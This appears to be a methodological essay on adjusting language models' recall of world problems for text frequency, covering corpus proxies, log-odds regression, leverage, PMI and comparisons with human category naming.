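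A word's frequency and the number of contexts it appears in have opposite effects on free recall in people. In the experiments that Criss and colleagues review, people recall more common words than rare ones from lists they have studied, at least when each list contains only common or only rare words. Among words of equal frequency, they recall more of those that appear in few contexts than of those that appear in many. If models behaved the same way, a baseline based only on frequency would set the expected rate too low for specialised problems and too high for general ones.

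It is quite uncertain whether these results apply to language models. The participants were recalling words they had just studied, while a model answers an open question from everything it learned in training. A question about world problems also acts partly as a cue, and cued recall shows a different pattern. Criss and colleagues had students study pairs of words and then produce one word when shown the other. Common words were easier to produce even when the number of contexts they appear in was held constant, but that number itself made little difference for the words students had to produce. Students did best when the cue was a word that appears in few contexts.

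Context variability is still worth including in the analysis, if only because it limits the influence of repetition. A press release copied on 1,000 websites adds 1,000 occurrences of its subject but only one context. Researchers could group near-identical pages, then count the different websites or topics in which an item appears. However, it will be hard to separate the effect of context variability from that of frequency. Criss and colleagues note that the two are highly correlated, and a study of 20 world problems has too few items to distinguish them well.

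### Using the model's own topics as a baseline

The researcher can also measure how often the model raises a subject when nobody asks about it. Kwon and Zou provide the largest set of such measurements. They tested sixteen models from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families, using 36 prompts that specified no topic. The prompts came in six styles, including conversational openings such as "Actually,", phrases from expository writing such as "This article presents", and bare punctuation.

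They also left out the chat template, the hidden markers that show a model which text comes from the user and where its reply should begin. Models tended to respond to these prompts with questions about what the user wanted when the template was included, but continued the text when it was left out. Each model produced 16,000 outputs of up to 4,096 tokens at a temperature of 1. After cutting off long stretches of repetition, Kwon and Zou had GPT-OSS-120B label each output with a subject and a narrower topic.

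The outputs covered many subjects, but the mix differed sharply between model families. Religion made up 4.6% of DeepSeek's outputs, 2.6% of Qwen's, 1.9% of Llama's and less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's. Mathematics and programming dominated GPT-OSS's outputs but made up only 22.7% of Qwen's and 19.9% of DeepSeek's. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou tentatively attribute to exam data in its training.

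These patterns do not seem to come from a few odd prompts or one unreliable labeller. When Kwon and Zou randomly split the prompts into halves with the same mix of styles, the two sets of topics were very similar. Two other models relabelled about 33,000 outputs, and the main differences between families remained, although all three labellers agreed on the subject of only 63% of them. Prompt style did affect the topics, with expository openings leading to more medicine and biology, and bare punctuation and conversational openings leading to more mathematics and programming.

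These rates are a better baseline than corpus counts in one respect: they come from the model itself, so they reflect all its training, including data that the developer never published. Kwon and Zou also released their outputs, so a researcher could search them for "climate change" or "pandemic" without running any of the sixteen models.

This baseline isn't enough on its own, because removing the chat template changes what models write. When asked for a metaphor about time, models with the template mostly compared it to a river or a weaver, but without the template they gave much more varied answers. A study that collects lists in ordinary chat should therefore measure the neutral rate in chat too, even if many of the replies are requests for clarification.

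A neutral rate can also be a poor guide to how the model will answer a question, because a topic that rarely comes up unprompted may come up readily when a question calls for it. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of its outputs, the lowest share of any model family, yet Kwon and Zou note that it does not necessarily do worse on legal tests. The neutral rate resembles marginal frequency in this respect, since it covers every kind of text the model might produce.

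The neutral rate may also reflect the priority the researcher is looking for. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, described earlier, treats the themes that models raise in open conversation as possible preferences. Subtracting how often those themes appear would treat the same behaviour as background. The neutral rate is therefore most useful as a second baseline, to show whether an item is unusually frequent only in the model's lists or in everything it writes.

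### Proxies for unpublished training data

When a model's training corpus is unpublished, the researcher has to count how often items appear in a proxy corpus. The infini-gram service covers several open corpora, including Dolma, the Pile and RedPajama, which was built to imitate the training data of Meta's first Llama model. Infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* offers indexes of monthly snapshots from January to July 2025 by Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. The API counts only single strings and is case-sensitive. Infini-News indexes news articles by the year in which a crawler collected them, so a researcher can exclude articles collected after a model's training ended.

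Proxies can give different frequencies even for a simple name. In the example queries in the documentation for infini-gram and infini-gram mini, "University of Washington" appears 2.35 million times in RedPajama and 3.20 million times in DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages. DCLM is about three times as large, so the name is 2.3 times as frequent in RedPajama, at 1.70 occurrences per million tokens compared with 0.74. An error of this size would distort a ranking only if it affected items unequally. For example, a corpus with more academic text will probably raise the frequency of "antimicrobial resistance" more than that of "crime".

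The disagreement is much worse for exact sentences. Nik Khah counted 747 sentences from six novels in OLMo-mix, the main corpus for OLMo 2, and in the Pile. The rank correlation between the two counts was 0.15. One sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about 100 times in OLMo-mix and 10 times in the Pile, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared 5 times in OLMo-mix and 14 times in the Pile. These counts depend heavily on how many copies of each book a corpus contains, so counts for the names of world problems should agree better, but the result is still a reason to measure that agreement.

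Databases are worse proxies for frequency than text is. When He and colleagues compared how often entities appear in Wikidata and in Dolma, they found a correlation of 0.29 on logarithmic scales and a rank correlation of 0.26. Using an item's prominence in Wikidata as its frequency would therefore introduce large errors into the residuals.

Some evidence suggests that an open corpus can roughly stand in for a closed one. He et al. asked models whether a famous person had a particular lesser-known sibling, then swapped the names and asked again. They defined "famous" and "lesser-known" by counts in Dolma, though nobody outside Meta knows how much Llama's training data overlaps with it. When the lesser-known sibling occurred fewer than 1,000 times, Llama 3.1 8B accepted the fact 88% of the time with the famous person first and 69% with the order reversed. OLMo 2 32B, which was trained on the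 OLMo data, showed the same pattern, with 79% and 68%. For facts about which places border each other, however, Llama slightly favored the opposite order. Dolma counts therefore separated very common names from very rare ones well enough for some questions, but these results are little evidence of whether the counts could distinguish two moderately common world problems.

### From raw counts to training exposure

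Even a perfect count of the right corpus is not a count of what the model saw. Developers mix sources in chosen proportions, and may go through a small, high-quality source several times while using only part of a large one. An item's exposure is then

exposure = sum over sources of (count in the source × number of passes through it)

Suppose two problems each occur 1,000 times in the collected text. Problem A occurs 900 times in web pages and 100 times in an encyclopedia, and problem B occurs 600 times in web pages and 400 times in the encyclopedia. If the developer trains the model on the web pages once and the encyclopedia five times, A appears 1,400 times during training and B appears 2,600 times, even though their raw counts are equal.

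The number of passes is often unpublished, but where the order of the training data is known, a researcher can count directly how often the model saw each item. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* adds up each entity's occurrences in the training data up to each saved copy of the model. Late stages of training matter too, and an index may omit them. Nik Khah notes that OLMo 2 finished its pretraining on a separate mix that the OLMo-mix index does not cover. Infini-gram has another index, named after the finished OLMo 2 13B assistant, that is about 35 billion tokens larger and presumably includes later data. The index that Mozafari and colleagues built includes the middle and long-document stages of OLMo 3's training.

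Deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, can make a model's exposure to an item lower than the item's raw count in the corpus. The Pythia models come in one version trained on the Pile and another trained on a deduplicated copy. The two versions could have very different exposure to a phrase that spread through reprinted news articles, although both were nominally trained on the same corpus.

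The effect of repetition on a model isn't proportional either. Nik Khah tested how well OLMo 2 1B's predictions distinguished sentences in its corpus from control sentences, most of which differed from a real one by a single word. The score was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999, where 0.50 is chance. It reached 0.83 only for twelve famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies. Those lines are common in both the Pile and OLMo-mix, so the test can't separate the effect of exposure from that of fame. Concepts may behave differently from exact sentences, but it is similarly hard to separate frequency from importance for world problems, because people regard many of the most frequent ones as the most important.

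Synthetic text, written by language models, is the hardest part to correct for. A developer may train a new model on an older model's answers, which may contain lists the older model tends to give. Web counts would miss these answers, so the new model would appear to name the listed items more often than frequency predicts. This is hard to detect from outside. In Kwon and Zou's study, one DeepSeek output contained a mathematics problem labelled as from a human and a solution labelled as from "gpt". Kwon and Zou could not determine whether DeepSeek had memorised a training example or invented one.

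Recent web pages create the opposite problem. A 2025 Common Crawl snapshot contains many pages written with the help of chatbots, so counting it can build the models' own habits into the baseline and shrink the residual. The Pile is a useful check because it dates from 2020, before ChatGPT. A researcher studying a closed model can calculate the baseline from the Pile, a recent web snapshot and at least one mixed corpus such as Dolma, then report how much each item's expected rate varies among them. That spread is likely to understate the true error, since none of these corpora contains the licensed books, private data and synthetic text that a developer may have added.

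## Computing the residual

A mention share lies between 0 and 1, while the corpus counts for five world problems might range from a thousand to a million. Before subtracting, the researcher needs a rule that converts a count into an expected mention share. One way is to fit a line to the counts and mention shares of the same items.

### Fitting the line

The researcher first converts each mention share p to log-odds, using the natural logarithm:

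log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A share of 0.50 has log-odds of 0, and a share of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. Log-odds have no upper limit, so the line can never predict that a model will name war in 110% of its lists. The researcher then regresses the log-odds on the base-10 logarithm of the count:

expected log-odds = a + b × log10(count)

residual = observed log-odds − expected log-odds

The slope b is the amount that a tenfold increase in frequency adds to the log-odds. The intercept a accounts for anything that raises the log-odds of all the items together, such as a habit of writing long lists. A residual of 0.7 means the odds of a mention are about twice what the line predicts. Least squares makes the residuals sum to zero, so each one compares an item with the others in the study, not with an absolute standard.

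*Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) runs a similar regression on a simpler recall task, phonemic fluency, in which people or models name words that begin with a given letter. It regresses how often each word came up on features of the word. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, word frequency was the strongest predictor, but shorter words and words that people learn earlier in life also came up more often. A researcher could therefore add the length of an item's name to the baseline. But that regression used 219 words, and a study of 20 world problems has room for one or two predictors at most.

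### A worked example

Suppose that a model names five problems at the rates below, and that the researcher has both a marginal and a conditional count for each. (All the figures are invented.)

| Item | Mention share | Log-odds | Marginal log10 count | Marginal residual | Conditional log10 count | Conditional residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| war | 0.60 | 0.41 | 6.0 | −1.18 | 3.4 | −0.64 |
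| poverty | 0.80 | 1.39 | 5.5 | 0.14 | 3.8 | −0.31 |
| climate change | 0.95 | 2.94 | 5.0 | 2.03 | 4.0 | 0.92 |
| pandemics | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4.5 | −0.58 | 3.0 | −0.38 |
| loss of control over AI | 0.30 | −0.85 | 3.0 | −0.41 | 2.0 | 0.41 |

The line for the marginal counts is −2.456 + 0.674 × log10(count). For climate change, it predicts log-odds of −2.456 + 0.674 × 5 = 0.91, or a share of 0.71. The observed log-odds are 2.94, so the residual is 2.03, and the odds of a mention are between seven and eight times those predicted from frequency. The line for the conditional counts is −4.549 + 1.644 × log10(count). With this line, the residual for climate change is only 0.92, because climate change is also the most common item in human lists.

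The residual for loss of control over AI changes sign depending on the baseline. The model names this risk in 30% of lists, while the marginal line predicts 39% and the conditional line predicts 22%. One researcher could report that the model underemphasizes the risk and another that it overemphasizes it, both using the same answers. The residual for poverty also changes sign, and only those for climate change, war and pandemics keep the same sign under both baselines.

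The conditional counts account for 80% of the variation in log-odds, and the marginal counts account for 28%. But the conditional baseline may fit better because it reflects the priorities of the people who wrote the lists, so its better fit isn't a sufficient reason to prefer it.

### How one rare item can set the line

The AI item is much rarer than the other four, so it pulls the line towards itself. Statisticians measure this pull as leverage:

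leverage = 1/n + (x − mean of x)² / (sum of all the squared deviations from the mean)

where x is the item's log10 count and n is the number of items. For the AI item and the marginal counts, leverage is 1/5 + 3.24/5.30 = 0.81. The maximum is 1, at which the line passes exactly through the point, whatever its value. Climate change has a leverage of only 0.21.

Dividing an item's residual by 1 minus its leverage gives the residual it would have had if the researcher had fitted the line without it. This changes the AI item's residual from −0.41 to about −2.2 for the marginal counts and from 0.41 to about 2.2 for the conditional counts. The residuals in the table are therefore small mainly because including the item moved both fitted lines close to it, so they don't show that frequency explains the item well.

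Removing the AI item also changes the marginal slope from 0.67 to −0.07. Frequency has almost no relation to the mention share among the four more common problems, so the AI item accounted for the whole slope. The refitted lines predict that the model will name loss of control over AI in 79% of its lists with the marginal counts and in 5% with the conditional counts. Both figures are extrapolations from four points, and they differ from the observed share by only 0.6 and 1.6 standard errors. With so few points, a difference has to exceed 4.3 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level.

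A study should therefore fit the line to several dozen items, with enough rare ones that no single item determines the slope. It should also report each item's residual from a line fitted without that item, since this takes little extra computation.

### Ratios and pointwise mutual information

A simpler method is to divide the mention share by the frequency. The logarithm of that ratio is called pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

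PMI = log(P(item given the question) / P(item))

PMI needs no regression because it fixes the slope in advance. It assumes that if only frequency affected a model's answers, the model would name an item ten times as often if the item were ten times as common. In the example, this assumption almost entirely determines the result, because the largest mention share is about three times the smallest, while the largest marginal count is a thousand times the smallest. The ratio for loss of control over AI is 500 times the ratio for war, and the five items rank in order from rarest to most common. The conditional counts also produce a ranking from rarest to most common.

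This bias towards rare words is well known in research on word meaning. Boyd-Graber describes a common correction in *Distributional Semantics*, which is to raise each count to the power 0.75 before converting the counts to proportions. In *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, Levy, Goldberg and Dagan attribute much of the apparent advantage of newer methods for representing word meaning to design choices like these. But in the example, a power of 0.75 leaves both rankings unchanged. The power that best fits the five mention shares to the marginal counts is about 0.13.

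A fixed slope is easier to defend when the baseline is a conditional mention rate. A model that reproduced human lists would name each item at the same rate as people do, so the researcher could subtract one log-odds from the other without fitting a line. The difference would still include the effect of any general tendency by the model to write longer lists than people do.

Researchers can also take the denominator of PMI from the model itself. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) did this in *Surface Form Competition* to stop language models from favouring multiple-choice answers merely because their wording was common. For example, when a question asks what to use to submerge oneself in water, a model may give "whirlpool bath" a low probability because "bathtub" takes most of the probability for the same idea. The researchers divided each answer's probability after the full question by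 its probability after a short neutral phrase typical of the task, such as "the answer is:". They used such a phrase because the models' estimates without one varied wildly.

This correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on one set of science questions from 33% to 58%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, it lowered accuracy from 58% to 54%. A similar study of world problems would compare an item's probability after "Humanity's biggest problem is" with its probability after "The topic is". It couldn't check the correction against right answers, as Holtzman and colleagues could, because there are none for a model's priorities.

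### Log-odds with an informative prior

Political scientists face a similar problem when they look for the words that distinguish two parties. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compared Democratic and Republican speeches about abortion in the US Senate. Subtracting one party's word proportions from the other's made "to" the most Democratic word and "the" the most Republican. Log-odds ratios instead picked out obscure words such as "bankruptcy". Neither measure allowed for sampling error, which is largest for common words when subtracting proportions and for rare words when comparing log-odds.

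They corrected this by adding imaginary earlier observations, called a prior, to both parties' counts in proportion to how common each word usually is. They then divided the difference in log-odds by its standard error:

d = ln[(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − ln[(y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

z = d / √(1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α))

Here y₁ and y₂ are the word's counts in the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are the groups' total counts, α is the number of imaginary observations of the word, and α₀ is the total of α over all words. A larger α₀ pulls every difference towards zero, most strongly where there is little real data. With this prior, "the", "of" and "be" dropped out of the 20 most Republican words, and "infant" and "brutal" entered.

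The method doesn't remove the bias of a fixed slope. Suppose the shares in the worked example come from 100 lists containing 315 mentions of the five problems, and the researcher compares those mentions with the marginal corpus counts, using a prior equivalent to 100 mentions. Loss of control over AI then has a d of 4.7 and a z of about 26, while climate change has a d of 1.5 and a z of about 15, so the rarest item still ranks first. These z-scores are also far too large, because the formula treats repeated runs of one model as independent observations.

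The method is better suited to comparing two models' lists, where both groups are the same kind of text. Monroe and colleagues note that the prior can come from general word frequencies in outside sources. The corpus count would then serve as the prior and only stabilize the estimates for rarely named items.

### Items a model always or never names

If a model names climate change in every list, its log-odds are infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to both the number of lists with the item and the number without it. With 100 lists, the log-odds become ln(100.5 / 0.5) = 5.3. With 1,000 lists they become 7.6, even though the model named climate change every time in both cases. A study should report the residual as a lower limit for an item the model always names and as an upper limit for one it never names.

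Logistic regression avoids the added 0.5 by modelling whether each item appears in each list. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) uses this approach to test whether models can restore scrambled expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. With the other predictors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in an expression's log frequency multiplied the odds of success by about 1.5. To check how well the regression predicted new cases, the researchers kept all the scrambled versions of an expression together, so they never tested the regression on an expression used to fit it. A study of lists should likewise keep all the runs for an item together, because five items have only five frequencies, however many lists the model writes.

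### Noisy counts

Random errors in the corpus counts flatten the slope. If V is the variance of the true log10 counts and E is the variance of the errors, the fitted slope is on average

true slope × V / (V + E)

If the frequency estimates are typically off by a factor of three in either direction, their errors have a standard deviation of about 0.48 on the log10 scale. In the worked example, errors of that size would reduce the marginal slope to about 83% of its true value, so the true slope would be about 0.81 instead of 0.67. The residual for war would then be −1.35 instead of −1.18, and the residual for loss of control over AI would be −0.16 instead of −0.41. A line that is too flat predicts values that are too low for common items and too high for rare ones, so part of the effect of frequency remains in the residuals and makes common items look like higher priorities than they are.

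The same errors reduce the slope more when the items have similar frequencies. Among the four more common problems alone, they would reduce it by more than half. But a wide range of frequencies can make frequency look like a better predictor than it is for ordinary comparisons. Mozafari and colleagues selected the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent entities of each type. Across both groups, the larger model's popularity comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.80 with frequency. The correlation was only 0.51 within the frequent group and 0.31 within the rare one. Twenty well-known world problems would probably resemble one group more than the two combined.

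A researcher who counts the items in two separate corpora can estimate V from the covariance of the two sets of log counts and use it to correct the slope. This corrects only for errors that the corpora don't share. Both counts will miss pronouns and unlisted names, so the slope will probably still be somewhat too flat.

### The items that never came up

Including only the items that the model named makes a high mention share look normal for a rare item. A rare item gets into such a study only if the model named it, so the rare items included are the ones with unusually high mention shares.

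Including items the model never named can change a residual greatly. Suppose nine other problems are as rare in the corpus as loss of control over AI, and the model named none of them in 100 lists. Adding them to the marginal regression, with the 0.5 correction, changes the AI item's residual from −0.41 to about +3.9. The model's lists are the same, but the regression now compares the AI item with equally rare problems.

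Parikh limited the candidate answers to those that at least one model had given, and notes that this favours the hypothesis that frequency explains the answers. In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, the regressions cover 394 words for people, 219 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 184 for o3-mini. The different totals suggest that each regression included only words produced by the people or model it covered.

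The researcher should therefore fix the candidates before collecting any lists, taking them from a source such as a register of global risks or the human passages behind the conditional count. The choice of candidates also affects the result, since someone could produce a large positive residual for AI by deliberately filling the register with obscure problems, so it is worth repeating the analysis with at least two independently chosen sets of candidates.

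### Intervals for a residual

A residual's interval has to allow for errors in both the lists and the baseline. With ten wordings and 50 runs of each, the example in the section on salience scores had a standard error of 0.066 for a mention share of 0.50, which is 0.066 / 0.25 = 0.26 on the log-odds scale. Even if the line were known exactly, errors in the lists would therefore give an interval of about 0.5 on either side of the residual of −0.58 for pandemics.

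The procedure for resampling wordings and runs needs two more steps:

1. For each resample of the lists, draw every corpus count at random from its plausible range. The range can come from the hand-checked sample of matches and from the disagreement between corpora.
2. Refit the line and record every item's residual.

The resulting interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of items. The researcher could resample the items too, but with only five, about a third of the resamples would omit the AI item. Its residual would shift between roughly −0.4 and −2.2 depending on whether it was included, and a single interval wouldn't show why. The ordinary 95% interval for the marginal slope runs from −1.3 to 2.6, which includes both no effect of frequency and an effect stronger than PMI assumes.

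*Back to the Future* (2025), a study of how predictable words are in speech, warns that replacing a variable with its residuals can change what the variable means. Here, the residual is the salience that frequency does not explain, which is harder to interpret than salience itself. In a later analysis that predicts a model's choices, putting the salience score and the frequency into one regression is usually clearer than calculating residuals first.

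### Comparing one model with others

A researcher can avoid counting text by comparing two models' log-odds for the same item. If each model has its own line and its own residual r, the difference between them is

(a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ − b₂) × log10(count) + (r₁ − r₂)

If the two models learned from similar text and respond to frequency equally, the frequency term cancels in the contrast between them, so the count isn't needed. If their slopes on log10 count differ by 0.3, frequency alone will separate war from loss of control over AI by 0.9 in the contrast, because the two topics' log10 counts differ by 3. The contrast can therefore show false differences in priorities between a model that follows frequency closely and one that doesn't.

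The simplest way to compute the residual is to compare one model's answers with the average of many other models. Parikh does this to score how unusual each model's answers are. The average may include models from the same family, which would hide anything the family shares. Parikh recalculated each model's score without the rest of its family, and the ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.993). But GPT-5.6 Sol, which belongs to the largest family in the study, moved from 25th most unusual to 17th.

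Comparing a model with other models can't detect a priority that they all share. If every model gives loss of control over AI more weight than its frequency in text would suggest, none will stand out. The result also depends on which models the researcher includes, so a positive difference means only that this model names the item more often than those models do.

### Comparing a tuned model with its base

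The base model is a natural comparison because the tuned model started from it and learned from the same pretraining text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, explain why the difference between two such models might reflect values. In one standard form of post-training, developers reward the model for good answers and penalise it for moving too far from the base model. The ideal result of that training is a model whose probability for each answer is proportional to

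base probability × exp(β × reward)

where β sets how strongly the reward counts against the penalty. Taking logarithms shows that ln(tuned probability / base probability) rises in step with the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. Under mild conditions, the log ratio between any two models therefore has the form of an implicit reward, even if no developer ever trained one model from the other. Because of the constant, only differences between answers to the same prompt mean anything.

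The raw log ratio is a poor score in practice. An answer whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion gets a log ratio of 6.9, though neither model will ever give it. An answer that rises from 0.2 to 0.6 gets only 1.1. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

where p and q are the answer's probabilities in the first and second model. The second answer now scores 0.44 and the first practically zero.

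To validate this score, they trained a small Gemma model to answer questions about the best thing in the world with one of ten words, such as "obedience" or "tradition". They then tested whether eight candidate scores could identify those words from the probabilities of the original and trained models. When the test used the same chat format as the training, four of the scores, including this one, put all ten words in the top ten. When the format differed, this score tied for the best result. The trained model gave one of the ten words on every test prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how well the score would detect a weaker change.

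The weighting also biases the score towards common answers. An answer that rises from 0.4 to 0.6 scores 0.20, while one that rises tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, scores 0.013. A large relative increase for a rarely named risk could easily go unnoticed. Formatting can affect the score too. When Christian and colleagues asked a Llama model and a Gemma model for "the greatest thing ever" in one word, the answer that most favoured Llama was "Freedom". The token that most favoured Gemma was the pair of asterisks that marks bold type, followed by "Love".

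A base model may also continue the question instead of answering it, which makes its mention rates hard to estimate. Parikh's base model never produced "serendipity", but the word's true rate could have been as high as 1.5%, so the log-odds contrast with the next stage of training could be as low as 2.3 or much higher. Parikh also read the probabilities of a fixed set of candidate answers directly from the models, which does not require sampling a usable reply.

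This contrast measures only what post-training changed. Christian and colleagues found that, as answers to positive questions, the pretrained version of Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while the pretrained version of Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. Subtracting each base model from its tuned version would remove that difference, along with any other priority that the model learned in pretraining and kept.

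## How much of recall text frequency explains

Nobody appears to have measured how well text frequency predicts a language model's list of world problems. The nearest evidence comes from simpler tasks, in which models judged how popular something is, named one member of a category, or listed words that begin with F. Frequency predicts the popularity judgements well, but is much worse at predicting which answer a model will give when many are equally correct.

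### Judging popularity

Mozafari and colleagues drew 5,000 entities at random from Wikidata for each of five types: people, places, organisations, works of art and products. They counted how often each occurs in the 7.4 trillion tokens of the OLMo training corpus, then kept the 200 most frequent and 200 least frequent of each type, 2,000 entities in all.

Two OLMo models then judged how popular these entities were. Each model rated every entity from 0 to 1,000, and the researchers averaged three ratings. Each model also compared entities in pairs, choosing the more popular one and briefly justifying its choice, and the researchers took the majority of three answers. They then used the Bradley–Terry model to convert the wins and losses into one score per entity, finding the scores that best fit the results of all the pairs.

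The table gives the average rank correlation between each measure and corpus frequency. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Entities | Wikipedia page views | 7B model, direct score | 7B model, comparison | 32B model, direct score | 32B model, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.755 | 0.614 | 0.737 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| 200 most frequent of each type | 0.408 | 0.302 | 0.450 | 0.358 | 0.509 |
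| 200 least frequent of each type | 0.101 | 0.235 | 0.283 | 0.243 | 0.308 |

The overall correlation of 0.795 is high in large part because the sample leaves out the middle 4,600 entities of each type. In any set of ranks, three-quarters of the variation lies between the top half and the bottom half. A model that ranked every frequent entity above every rare one, but ordered each group at random, would therefore score 0.75. With the 32B model's correlations within the two groups, perfect separation would give 0.75 + 0.25 × (0.509 + 0.308) / 2 = 0.85. The actual correlation is lower, so the model must have ranked some rare entities above frequent ones.

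Within the groups, the results also vary by entity type. The correlation between the 32B model's comparisons and frequency was 0.70 for frequent places but only 0.39 for frequent works of art. Among rare entities, it was 0.48 for products and 0.14 for people.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow corpus frequency more closely than Wikipedia page views. However, every correlation they report is with corpus frequency. Their results support a different and weaker claim, that the 32B model's comparisons correlate with corpus frequency slightly more strongly than page views do.

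The bigger limitation for frequency-adjusted recall is that the models were judging popularity rather than recalling items. How often something appears in text is good evidence of its popularity, so it was sensible for a model to rely on frequency. The same model might rely on frequency much less when asked "What are humanity's biggest problems?", because that question isn't about what people write about most.

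Frequency affects whether a model can retrieve a fact. *NanoKnow* (2026) counts the training documents that contain the answer to each question in two sets of factual questions. A small model called nanochat, answering from memory, was more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on those with rare ones. Accuracy also rose with frequency when the model could consult a relevant text, so questions with frequent answers may be easier. A wrong reply to these questions usually means that retrieval failed, because each has one right answer, whereas a model asked to name a tree can retrieve dozens and has to choose one.

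### The One-Word Census

Parikh's One-Word Census tests that situation on a large scale. It gave 105 models from more than twenty developers 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree" and "Name a tool", each followed by the instruction to reply with one word. Each model was to answer each prompt eight times, in separate conversations with no other instructions. The census collected 78,348 valid answers out of a planned 80,640, because some models went out of service before the set of prompts reached its full size. A program merged plurals and spelling variants and then compared the words directly, so the results don't depend on another model to judge which answers are similar.

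To measure how unusual a model's answers are, Parikh calculates the surprisal of each one:

surprisal = −log2[(c + 1) / (N + V)]

Here c is the number of times the other models gave the same answer, N is the total number of answers they gave in that category, and V is the number of different answers that they or the model itself gave. Adding 1 to the count keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave. Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 answers to "Name a tree", 790 of them were "oak", and they and the model itself named 20 different trees in all. "Oak" then scores 0.11 bits, and a tree that none of the other models named scores about 9.7 bits. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers.

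The scores ran from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 bits for Microsoft's Phi-4. Lightly tuned models and those tuned to play characters gave the most unusual answers, while the major developers' assistants mostly gave common ones. Reasoning before answering made models more conventional. The 25 models with optional reasoning averaged 1.54 bits with it on and 2.10 bits with it off.

In 28 of the 96 categories, at least 80% of replies were the same. "Oak" and "hammer" each made up 95% of replies in their categories, and "rose" and "carrot" each made up 92%. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58%. "Pick a word" allows almost any English word, but 372 of the models' 816 answers (46%) were "serendipity". The next most common, "apple", appeared 44 times.

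The one-word instruction doesn't seem to cause this agreement. When Parikh left the instruction out and took the first answer in each longer reply, "oak" led with 95% and "apple" led the fruits with 84%, almost the same as before. Names of people were an exception, as "Picasso" was the most common painter in one-word replies, at 59%, but Vincent van Gogh led when the models could use more words.

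Small or unusual models don't account for the agreement either. The 87 models from major developers agreed slightly more than the full set did. The other 18 models gave a wider range of answers, but the two groups had the same most common answer in 82 of the 96 categories.

### Why common words lose

Parikh then tested whether the models were naming the most common words. Using a published list of word frequencies from several bodies of text, Parikh compared all the answers that any model had given in a category. The most common answer was also the most frequent of these words in text in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" occurs about 13 times per million words and "carrot" about 4 times, yet "potato" was only 4 of the 828 vegetables named. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in text frequency among the 122 different answers to "Pick a word".

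Within a category, the models still tended to give more common words more often, although the most common word was seldom their top answer. The rank correlation between a word's frequency and the number of times the models gave it averaged 0.30 across categories, and it was positive in 82 of the 95 categories where Parikh could calculate it.

Text frequency also failed to predict how often the models gave their most common answer. A program that picked among the same candidates in proportion to their text frequency would give that answer 12% of the time on average, whereas the models gave it 63% of the time. Across categories, the most common answer's share of responses had almost no correlation (0.08) with its text frequency.

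A low sampling temperature can't reconcile the models' answers with the frequency explanation. It makes a model's most probable answer appear more often but doesn't change which answer is most probable. If the models ranked vegetables by word frequency, a low temperature would make them say "potato" more often, not "carrot".

The test has two limitations for a study of priorities. Its word list measures frequency in general text, not in the text that any of the models learned from. It also measures marginal frequency, which counts "oak" in descriptions of furniture and forests as well as where it is given as an example of a tree. Writers could mention potatoes more often than carrots but still use "carrot" most often as an example of a vegetable. The Census is therefore strong evidence against a marginal baseline for this kind of question, but little evidence about a conditional one.

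"Serendipity" shows how different the two kinds of frequency can be. Parikh found the word in only 395 of the 2.15 million example answers that OLMo's developers used in post-training. But some of those examples include an imitation software tool that returns random words, a task very close to "Pick a word". The tool returns "serendipity" most often, 21 times. Parikh presents this as a correlation, not a demonstrated cause. Two smaller models with open training data never gave the word in 50 attempts each.

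The models' answers also depend on what the question asks for. In an earlier round with 44 models, "Name a fruit" produced four different fruits. "Name an unusual fruit" produced twelve, but durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%. Neither is likely to be among the most common fruit words in English, so the question determined the top answer far more than overall frequency in text did.

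How often a word appears in text seems to be separate from its typicality, which psychologists measure by asking people how good an example of its category an item is. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (Roberts, Moore et al., 2023) found no correlation between such ratings and how often the items occurred in the training text of BERT, an early language model. In people, typicality also affects how readily an item comes to mind. The study didn't ask models to name members of a category, so it can't show that typicality is why a model listed "oak", but it does show that adjusting for frequency would leave any effect of typicality in place.

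### The same questions put to people

Human answers are closer to a conditional baseline, because they show what people name when asked the same kind of question. Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 of the categories with those from a 2004 study that recorded the first example each participant gave. The models agreed more than people did in 18 of the 20. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the human ones. For trees, "oak" made up 95% of the models' answers, while 31% of people named it first.

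The models rarely gave the answers that were second most common among people. "Orange" was 14% of the first fruits that people named and "tomato" 11% of the first vegetables, but each made up less than 1% of the models' answers. There is some reason to leave out the tomato, since it is botanically a fruit. The models differed most clearly from people on "Name a country". Of the participants, who were American students, 66% named the United States. The models named it twice in 820 answers and otherwise chose Japan, France, Canada and other countries.

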